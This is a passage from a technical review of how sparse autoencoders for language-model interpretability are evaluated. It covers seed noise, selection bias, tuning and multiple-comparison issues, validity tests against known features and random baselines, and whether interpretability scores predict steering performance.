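The table also casts doubt on using checkpoints to estimate seed noise in SAEs. For SCR with 20 latents, the training seed accounts for four times as much variance as the checkpoint, so someone who looked only at checkpoints would underestimate the noise. For TPP with 100 latents, the checkpoint accounts for 11 times as much variance as the seed.

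### Winners that change with the seed

For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with 10 latents and the original sparse-probing score with one latent, the best variant was different on each of the three seeds. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have reported a different winner depending on the seed.

All three picks differed for nine of the 34 scores, which is fewer than chance alone would produce. If each pick were made at random from the four variants, a score's three picks would all differ with probability 1 × 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin presents the count as an illustration of the low variant shares, not as separate evidence.

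Agreement between seeds is more informative because it is less likely to happen by chance. Three random picks coincide with probability 1/16, so chance alone would give about two of the 34 scores the same winner on every seed, but nine had one. Some scores therefore carry a real signal about these variants, though the winner depends on the score. Reconstruction error was best on every seed with one random group size per step, while the sae-probes score with five latents was always best with two.

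### Larger differences are easier to detect

Chanin also trained four SAEs that differed much more: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with k = 50 and k = 100. Each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens with a single seed. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the spread between checkpoints, after removing each run's trend. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 4.2 for original sparse probing with one latent. It was 1.8 for automated interpretability and 1.0 for RAVEL's cause score, so on the cause score the four SAEs differed no more than checkpoints of one SAE did.

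Heineman and colleagues tested a similar ratio on language model benchmarks. They asked whether a benchmark would rank small models, each trained on different text, in the same order as larger models trained on the same texts. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this fairly well (r = 0.79), but neither signal nor noise did so alone. A noisy benchmark can therefore still be useful if the models' scores differ enough.

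The SAEBench scores also agreed more with each other when the SAEs were very different. Chanin measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank the SAEs identically and −1 when the orders are reversed. Among scores with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 1, the average correlation was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka SAEs.

Both averages come from rankings of only four SAEs, and many of the scores come from the same test at different settings. Part of the agreement may reflect sparsity, since two of the very different SAEs had twice as many active latents as the others. Each SAE was trained with only one seed, so the signal-to-noise ratios leave out seed noise. Sparse probing with one latent had a fairly high ratio here, but on the Matryoshka panel the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in that score.

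### The best of many equal runs

Researchers often train many versions of a tool and report the best one. Its score is too high on average, because the best score is likely to be due partly to luck.

This bias grows with the number of attempts. If equally good SAEs have normally distributed errors, the best of two scores 0.56 standard deviations above the true mean on average. The best of five scores 1.16 above it, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of 20 about 1.87. On SCR with 500 latents, the best of 20 would therefore score 1.87 × 0.022 = 0.041 above the true mean on average from evaluation noise alone. Noise from training seeds would add to this.

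The bias also invalidates the threshold for comparing two SAEs. Suppose σ is exactly 0.022, which makes the threshold 2.77 × 0.022 = 0.061. If a researcher compares the best of 20 versions of a new design with one version of an equally good old design, the new design scores more than 0.061 higher about 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% without the selection.

Scoring the selected SAE again with new evaluation seeds removes the part of its lead that came from evaluation noise, but the researcher has to train that design again to remove the part that came from a lucky training seed.

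### Unequal tuning budgets

Real hyperparameter settings are not equally good, so additional attempts also find better settings. A design with more attempts then benefits from both luck and better tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggest reporting the expected best score for every number of attempts n up to the number of runs available:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

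The sum runs over the observed scores v, and the two probabilities are the share of runs that score at most v and the share that score below v. The difference in brackets is the probability that v is the best of n random draws. With scores of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.80, and n = 2, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the sum is 0.762.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. In the example, the formula allows the same run to be drawn twice, which makes drawing the best run less likely. The unbiased estimate is the mean of the best scores from the three pairs of different runs (0.72, 0.80 and 0.80), which is 0.773.

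Even an imperfect curve can show that a ranking depends on the budget. Dodge and colleagues tuned a simple logistic regression and a neural network on a sentiment task, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy when fewer than ten settings were tried, and the network did when more were tried.

If a method wins with a larger tuning budget than its rival, the budget might be the reason. If it wins with a smaller one, more tuning would only be expected to increase its lead. Dodge and colleagues point out that giving each method the same number of attempts is not always fair either. One attempt may take much more compute for one method than for another, and years of experience may already have narrowed the range of settings for a familiar method.

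A poorly tuned baseline can account for a large apparent advance. Many papers had reported that new training algorithms were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice for language models. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a small model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

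Using the same settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair. In the same study, the best value for weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, was about 0.6 for one algorithm and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) therefore recommends comparable tuning budgets and warns that copying AdamW's settings can put a new method at a disadvantage. SAEBench may have the same problem because it uses a single learning rate.

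SAEs with a sparsity penalty create another imbalance because researchers may need several training runs to reach the intended L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this with their automatic controller, which needs only one run.

Tuning also adds noise. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the whole tuning process 20 times with each of three search methods, trying up to 200 settings each time. The final scores varied about as much between repeats as they did between different initial weights. Two laboratories that tune the same method equally hard can therefore report different results.

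Most researchers tune once and then repeat the training with several seeds. Because the repeats share the same tuned settings, their errors are correlated, and averaging removes only part of the noise:

variance of the average = v/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × v

Here v is the variance of a single run, k is the number of runs and ρ is the average correlation between them. With ρ = 0.3, ten runs reduce the variance to 0.37 v and 100 runs to 0.31 v, but no number of runs can reduce it below 0.30 v.

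In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights gave an estimate at best about as precise as one from two fully independent repeats. Also varying the data split, the data order and the other random choices made the estimate more precise without more compute. Similarly, if SAEBench's shared text order suits one architecture better, training with more seeds on that order will not remove the advantage.

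### Many scores and many comparisons

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison, but a sweep involves many. If two designs are equally good and a researcher compares them on 34 scores, an average of 34 × 0.05 = 1.7 tests will show a difference that does not exist. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁴, or about 83%. SAEBench's scores are partly correlated, which changes this probability but not the average.

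Comparing several designs multiplies the number of tests. Chanin's four Matryoshka variants form six pairs, so testing every pair on every score would take 204 tests and give about ten false findings.

A consistent lead across sparsity levels is also weaker evidence of a real difference when many pairs of architectures are compared. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing at several levels partly to rule out statistical noise. If two equal architectures have independent errors at six levels, one leads at all six with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3%. But seven architectures form 21 pairs, so chance alone would produce an average of about 0.7 such leads per score.

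The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 34 tests, the level for each is about 0.15%. With s estimated from only five evaluations, this raises the threshold for a difference between two single evaluations from 3.93 s to about 11 s, which is 0.24 on SCR with 500 latents. Estimating s from 20 evaluations instead of five would roughly halve the threshold.

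## Do the scores used to rank dictionaries measure their quality?

Even a precise score can measure the wrong thing. A valid score should be higher for better dictionaries when their quality is known, and it should fall when researchers damage a dictionary. Recent studies have run both tests on the SAEBench scores.

### Benchmark scores against known features

Chanin tested three of the scores on the 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, which cover five architectures at seven L0 levels. Artificial activations contain no professions or languages, so the tasks had to be built from the true features. The probing tasks are to detect whether a certain feature is active, or whether at least one of two features is, as with the capital and lowercase forms of a letter. For TPP, four sibling features from the same tree replace four professions. For SCR, two features from different trees replace profession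 and gender. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither can be tested this way.

Chanin also built an oracle whose latents point exactly along the 4,096 most common true features and are active exactly when those features are. A valid score should rank it first. As a negative control, some tasks concern rarer features, which an SAE with 4,096 latents should have no room to represent, so scores on those tasks should not track quality.

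The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and MCC, the average similarity between latents and their matched true features. The three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 latents in TPP and SCR.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
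| Sparse probing, single rare features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery at every setting and was mostly unaffected by the rare features. But it saturates. Using 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore identify a poor dictionary but hardly distinguishes a good one from a better one. It also tracked F1 less closely than it tracked MCC. Chanin explains that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is active too often barely reduces its accuracy.

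These correlations pool all seven L0 levels, so sparsity may confound them. MCC tends to rise with L0, and if probing accuracy does too, part of their correlation comes from sparsity. Correlations within each L0 level would avoid this problem, but each would use only five SAEs.

TPP did not correlate with MCC at its usual setting of ten latents. With more latents it did, but the correlation was even stronger on features that the SAEs were not expected to contain. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing of common and rare features.

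With ten latents removed, SCR tracked MCC about as well as sparse probing did, yet it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At 50 latents, its correlation with MCC was already negative (−0.31), so better dictionaries tended to score lower. One possible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents, even when fewer represent the concept. If the oracle represents the spurious feature with one latent, the other nine latents removed represent something else. A worse dictionary may spread the feature over ten latents, so that all ten removed are relevant. The oracle's disadvantage would grow with the number of latents removed.

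SCR also depends on details of the test. Changing the batch size used to train its probes from 16 to 64 lowered its correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54, in a comparison that included the oracle and the damaged SAEs. In three variants of the synthetic world, the correlation at ten latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The oracle's low rank is stronger evidence against SCR than this variation.

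### Scores that fall during training

Scores should also improve as an SAE trains. Chanin scored the panel of four very different SAEs at 28 checkpoints each. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score all rose. TPP rose when ten or fewer latents were removed, but both TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more were removed. SCR fell even at ten for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

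Chanin argues that the decline at 500 latents implies, absurdly, that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the measured slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they show only that further training after that point lowers the score. The decline could also partly reflect a real loss of quality. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often scored better on absorption, so some concepts may become less well separated as an SAE learns to exploit sparsity.

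That defence is hard to maintain for SCR at large settings, because the score was also negatively related to known quality on the synthetic SAEs. The evidence on TPP with 500 latents is less consistent, since the score fell during training but had a correlation of 0.60 with MCC on the synthetic SAEs.

### Why shuffling the decoder leaves some scores unchanged

Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a 16k-latent Gemma Scope dictionary but left the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, unchanged. A second damaged version had random weights throughout and a threshold that kept L0 at about 125, as in the original. The probing scores in the table use five latents, and SCR and TPP use ten. To save compute, the evaluations used fewer datasets and latents than usual, so the scores can be compared only with others in the table.

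| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Wholly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling did not affect the first three scores because they never use the decoder. Suppose one latent is active on French text and another on commas, and their decoder directions are swapped. The first latent is still active on French text, so a probe can still use it to recognise French, and the description "French text" still predicts when it is active. But anyone who adds its direction to an activation to make the model write French will now add the comma direction. Probing and automated interpretability therefore measure whether a latent detects something, but not whether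 its direction is right.

RAVEL, SCR and TPP edit the latents and decode the result, so a wrong direction lowers their scores. RAVEL and SCR fall by much more than the noise. Chanin counts TPP as detecting the damage too, but its fall of 0.042 is only about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the original dictionary's score (0.029).

The wholly random SAE scored worse on every test, though its probing accuracy of 0.74 could be mistaken for that of a weak but real dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will be related to almost any concept by chance. Its interpretability score of 0.694 is below the score of about 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "no". The original dictionary's 0.790 is therefore closer to the bottom of the useful range than to the top.

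### Partly random dictionaries with nearly full scores

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with random ones, but left only part of each dictionary random. They trained every version on 500 million tokens, with the same initial weights and data order, and used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps the random direction it started with. Training adjusts only the encoder.
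- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. Training adjusts the latents' thresholds and directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder trains freely.

The paper's headline is that such baselines match fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's overall score), and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance. However, these figures do not all come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder supplies those for editing and reconstruction, and the frozen decoder the one for probing. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, are more mixed:

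| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. Korznikov and colleagues compared a trained SAE with a frozen one 30 times on each score, across two architectures and three model layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. The other 19 comparisons on probing and editing do not show that the two are equal, because a test with three seeds per side misses many real differences.

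The wholly random SAE in the audit did far worse than these frozen baselines because the baselines still train their other parts. Where the two studies leave the same part random, they agree. Probing uses only the encoder, so for this test a frozen encoder is about as random as Chanin's random SAE. With five latents, the frozen encoder scored 0.118 below full training, and the random SAE scored 0.114 below the original. With one latent, the frozen encoder scored 0.638, no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from a single entry of the raw activation. On editing, where the decoder matters, the frozen encoder reached 0.641 because its decoder could learn, while the wholly random SAE scored only 0.291.

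The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive baseline, but it is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the baseline does well without learning meaningful directions. That bound concerns exact matches. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction r that is perpendicular to a true feature f, as almost all directions nearly are in 2,304 dimensions. It may then move to

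d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

which has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature. For comparison, the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with f. The soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a substantial part of every feature it represents.

A harder test raises the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits a latent's similarity with the feature to 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681 and the one-latent probing score 0.637. The editing and probing scores changed little even though the directions became much less accurate, which supports the paper's more modest claim that high scores do not guarantee good directions.

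Close scores can also mean that a test isn't working. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, and nearly all the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the test averages a cause score, which it would fail, with an isolation score, which would be perfect. One frozen baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and had chance accuracy in probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. Because trained SAEs barely outscore even a useless baseline on this test, the close scores don't show that the baselines are as good as trained SAEs.

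The interpretability result is harder to dismiss. Each latent was tested on 50 texts that activated it and 50 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5, and the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored within about 0.02 of the fully trained one. Many of its latents had sensible descriptions, such as expressions of time that refer to future events and deadlines. This comparison used a single run and 200 latents per SAE. The SAE with a frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. A high automated interpretability score therefore seems to require a trained encoder, but not accurate directions.

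### Dictionaries trained on random models

A dictionary can also be fully trained on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before its first training step, a version with every weight matrix replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, and a version that kept only the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output). As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

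A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text fitted the description. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions. Explained variance was often similar for trained and random models.

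The control suggests why a random model's latents can be interpretable. In a random model, every occurrence of "trainers" still starts from the same vector, and the random layers transform that vector without erasing it. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is a sum of equally few directions. An SAE can recover one of them as a latent for the word "trainers", and a description of that latent is easy to write and score. The control uses fresh noise for every token, so it has no such pattern for an SAE to recover.

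Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens each latent responded to, using the entropy of its activity over tokens. Latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, and some of these latents had accurate descriptions. In random models, descriptions were usually less accurate for latents that responded to more varied tokens. The average score does not reflect this difference because an accurate description counts the same whether the latent responds to a single word or an abstract concept.

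The average interpretability score can also hide defects in the SAE itself. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse than much larger dictionaries did, but their interpretability scores were similar.

### How defenders of SAEs reply

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarises responses from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accept the random-model result but attribute it partly to the automated interpretability pipeline that produces the scores. The entropy measurements support this explanation, since latents for single words are the easiest to describe. The reply defends SAEs by questioning the score, which is one of the main reasons people have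 given for trusting SAEs.

Another reply is that the SAEs worked correctly. A random model's activations do contain the identity of each token, so a latent for "trainers" describes them correctly. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might faithfully interpret this simple computation. They claim only that an average interpretability score cannot show whether SAEs find anything more in trained models.

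Other tests separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which automated interpretability distinguished the two well. They also cite a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In SAEBench's comparison on Pythia-1B, the trained model scored far higher on sparse probing than the random one. Another possible test is whether latents reappear under a new training seed.

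A defender could also say that single latents are the wrong unit, because an SAE might represent a concept with a group of latents. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents worked only in groups would be poorly suited to its main uses. They add that the best frozen baseline came within 3 to 8% of full training even with five-latent probes. But they chose the best of several baselines separately for each comparison, and they calculated the percentages without subtracting the score of about 0.5 that guessing would get. On the Gemma layer in the table above, full training scored 0.349 above chance and the soft-frozen decoder 0.223, about a third less. Trained SAEs therefore have a clearer advantage when latents are used in groups than the paper suggests.

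Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They think a new architecture that clearly beat all three baselines would provide stronger evidence of real feature learning.

### Rereading the SAEBench results for Matryoshka SAEs

The five SAEBench scores on which Matryoshka SAEs led now deserve different degrees of trust.

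| Score | Matryoshka result | What later tests found about the score |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 30 to 40% better | Not audited |
| SCR | 30 to 40% better | Perfect oracle below 11 of 35 SAEs; negative at large settings |
| TPP | Best | Unrelated to recovery at the usual setting |
| RAVEL | Best | Detects a shuffled decoder; not tested against true features |
| Sparse probing | Best, by little | Tracks recovery but saturates; ignores the decoder |

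Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, because its scores at the usual setting had no relation to recovery. But SAEBench's SCR results mostly use 20 latents, where SCR still correlated positively with MCC on a smaller set of 15 synthetic SAEs. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs may reflect a real advantage, but a score that ranks a perfect dictionary below ordinary ones cannot show that they are 30 to 40% better at separating concepts.

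The claim that the Matryoshka advantage grows with width loses much of its support. It was based largely on SCR, and three of the six intervention sizes that Karvonen and colleagues checked (50, 100 and 500 latents) are in the range where SCR fell during training and had a negative or near-zero correlation with recovery. The other evidence for the claim is that absorption worsened only slightly with width for Matryoshka SAEs. The finding that concepts separate best at an L0 above 400 was based on TPP and RAVEL, and only RAVEL still supports it.

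RAVEL is a better measure of dictionary quality because it uses both the SAE's encoder and its decoder, and a wholly random dictionary scores badly on it. However, it doesn't strictly test the decoder's directions, since an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored as well as a fully trained one. Sparse probing has the best evidence of validity, but SAE architectures scored similarly on it.

That leaves absorption as the main support for Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin, who led the work that introduced the original absorption score, left it out of the audit because it is meant to diagnose one defect, not to measure overall quality. Its omission is not evidence for or against the score. The nested training loss gives independent support for the result because it favors keeping general latents active. But SAEBench measures absorption only on the first letters of words, so the 30 to 40% advantage may not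 hold for other kinds of concepts.

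## Do better scores predict more useful tools?

A score that is only loosely related to a model's true features could still be useful if it predicted how well a dictionary performs a task. Researchers have studied this most for steering, in which they add a latent's direction to a model's activations so that the model writes about a chosen concept.

### Ninety dictionaries, scored for interpretability and steering

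Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs to test whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. The SAEs cover every combination of three base models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five architectures (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) and six L0 levels from 50 to 820. Each has about 16,000 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues averaged the automated interpretability scores of 100 randomly chosen latents.

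They took the steering score from a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built to compare ways of controlling a model. To steer with a latent, the researcher adds its direction v to the activation x:

x_steered = x + α·m·v

Here m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its largest observed value, and α is the steering factor. The model then answers an ordinary instruction, and a language model judge rates the answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it is relevant to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

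steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so an answer that repeats the concept word endlessly gets zero however clearly the concept is present. Wang and colleagues tried six steering factors on five instructions, kept the best factor, and scored it on five other instructions.

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A version meant to control for confounders gave 0.25.

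### How much of the association is due to sparsity?

That control is weaker than the one in the method of Jiang and colleagues, where the runs in each group differ in a single setting. The groups in this study hold one setting fixed and let the other two vary. For example, the 18 SAEs of one architecture cover three base models and six L0 levels, so 108 of their 153 pairs compare SAEs for different base models. A positive tau in such a group may reflect the base model, the sparsity or both.

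The published figures allow a rough check. Tau is an average over pairs, so the overall value and the values for pairs that share a setting determine the value for the remaining pairs.

| Setting | Tau, pairs that share it | Tau, pairs that differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Architecture | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| L0 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Differences in sparsity probably inflate the association. Among SAEs with the same L0, tau falls to 0.17, and its interval (−0.03 to 0.36) includes zero. Differences between base models don't inflate the association, since it is at least as strong within a single model. Fixing both L0 and the base model would be a stricter test, but it would leave only five SAEs in each group.

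The association also changes with L0:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals beside these values by shuffling the scores, so each interval gives the range to expect if interpretability and steering were unrelated. The intervals are easy to misread as margins of error around the estimates. Only the estimate at an L0 of 50 lies outside its interval, at 0.54 compared with a range of −0.37 to 0.37. The values at 520 and 820 are compatible with no association, but with 15 SAEs each they are also compatible with a modest one in either direction.

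The downward trend over all six levels is more convincing than any single value. If the SAEs were independent, the slope would be about 2.9 standard errors from zero. Interpretability therefore probably predicts steering better in sparse dictionaries than in dense ones.

The study's 4,005 pairs overstate the amount of evidence, because each SAE appears in 89 of them. If the pairs were independent, the interval around 0.298 would be about 0.27 to 0.33. The published interval is much wider, roughly what 90 independent SAEs would give. Even that is too narrow for predicting the result on a fourth base model, because the sweep covers only three, with one layer from each.

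Averaging over 100 latents instead of SAEBench's 1,000 makes the sampling noise about three times as large, which weakens the correlation measured by tau. But both scores depend on the written descriptions of the latents, which strengthens it. If a description is wrong, the judge predicts the latent's activity badly and also fails to find the described concept in the steered text, even if the latent strongly promotes some other concept. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the quality of the descriptions rather than the dictionaries.

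### Does the association vanish among the latents that steer best?

Most latents steer poorly, so Wang and colleagues looked for a way to find the ones that steer well that takes little compute. They amplify one latent while the model reads the phrase "From my experience," and measure how much the negative logarithm of the top next-token probability changes. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the measure falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They rank latents by this change, test several subsets from both ends of the ranking and keep the best subset for each SAE.

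| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by an earlier method, the output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the earlier method, but the improvement calculated from these averages is about 30%. The larger figure may come from averaging the percentage improvements of individual SAEs, which gives great weight to SAEs with low scores. Keeping the best of several small subsets also favours those that scored well by chance.

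After selection, tau was −0.069, with an interval of −0.202 to 0.067. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective steering latents. The calculation does not test that claim, because it compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and not with the steering score after selection. Take two invented SAEs:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
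|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |

B is more interpretable and steers better both before and after selection, but it gains less because it started higher. If interpretability predicts the starting score, this effect alone makes interpretability correlate negatively with the gain. The interpretability score is also still measured over the whole dictionary, so it does not describe the selected latents.

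Selecting latents could weaken the association even if the right outcome is measured. Keeping only latents with strong effects on the output makes the SAEs perform more similarly at steering, which leaves less variation for interpretability to predict. The result would then suggest that effect on the output is a better criterion for choosing latents, which is useful to know but doesn't show that readable latents steer badly.

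### Why a readable latent may not steer

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), the source of the earlier selection method, separates a latent's input role from its output role. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, found by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into predictions. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score measures how much the listed tokens rise in probability and rank when the researcher amplifies the latent after a neutral phrase.

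Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score in a sample of 6,800 from Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school". Steering with a latent in layer 22, which had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

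Automated interpretability ignores a latent's direction, as the shuffled decoder showed, so it can give the "primary" latent full marks.

Output scores are not enough to choose which latents to combine, however. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked latents statistically and steered with the top k together, for k from 100 to 1,500. Steering did not improve consistently as k grew. When the researchers replaced the lower half of the top k with random latents from somewhat further down the ranking, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original. Some random sets would do so by luck, but the result suggests that a latent's individual rank is only a rough guide to its value in a group.

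### How SAEs compare with simple baselines

The best dictionary in a sweep can still be worse than a method that needs no dictionary. Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need labels.

One such method, difference-in-means (DiffMean), subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Another, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. In the table, "SAE" uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, while "SAE-A" uses the latent that best separates the labelled examples. AUROC measures detection as the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

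| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, scored 0.615 on steering. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, about as well as the best SAE latents.

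The table also shows that a good detection score is no reason to expect good steering. Using labels to choose latents raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either version of the SAE.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly at least partly because of their automatic descriptions, many of which are shallow and concern single tokens. A latent with a wrong description can fail both tests even if its direction works well for something else.

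### Replies to AxBench

Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores.

| Layer | SAE in AxBench | SAE, no filter | SAE, filtered | LoRA in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement from better selection. The filter accounts for most of the improvement at layer 20, but at layer 31 three-quarters of it was there before any filtering and must come from other differences in set-up. The filter also removes the concepts that belong to the dropped latents, so the filtered SAEs are tested on only a selected subset of concepts, while the LoRA average covers all 500.

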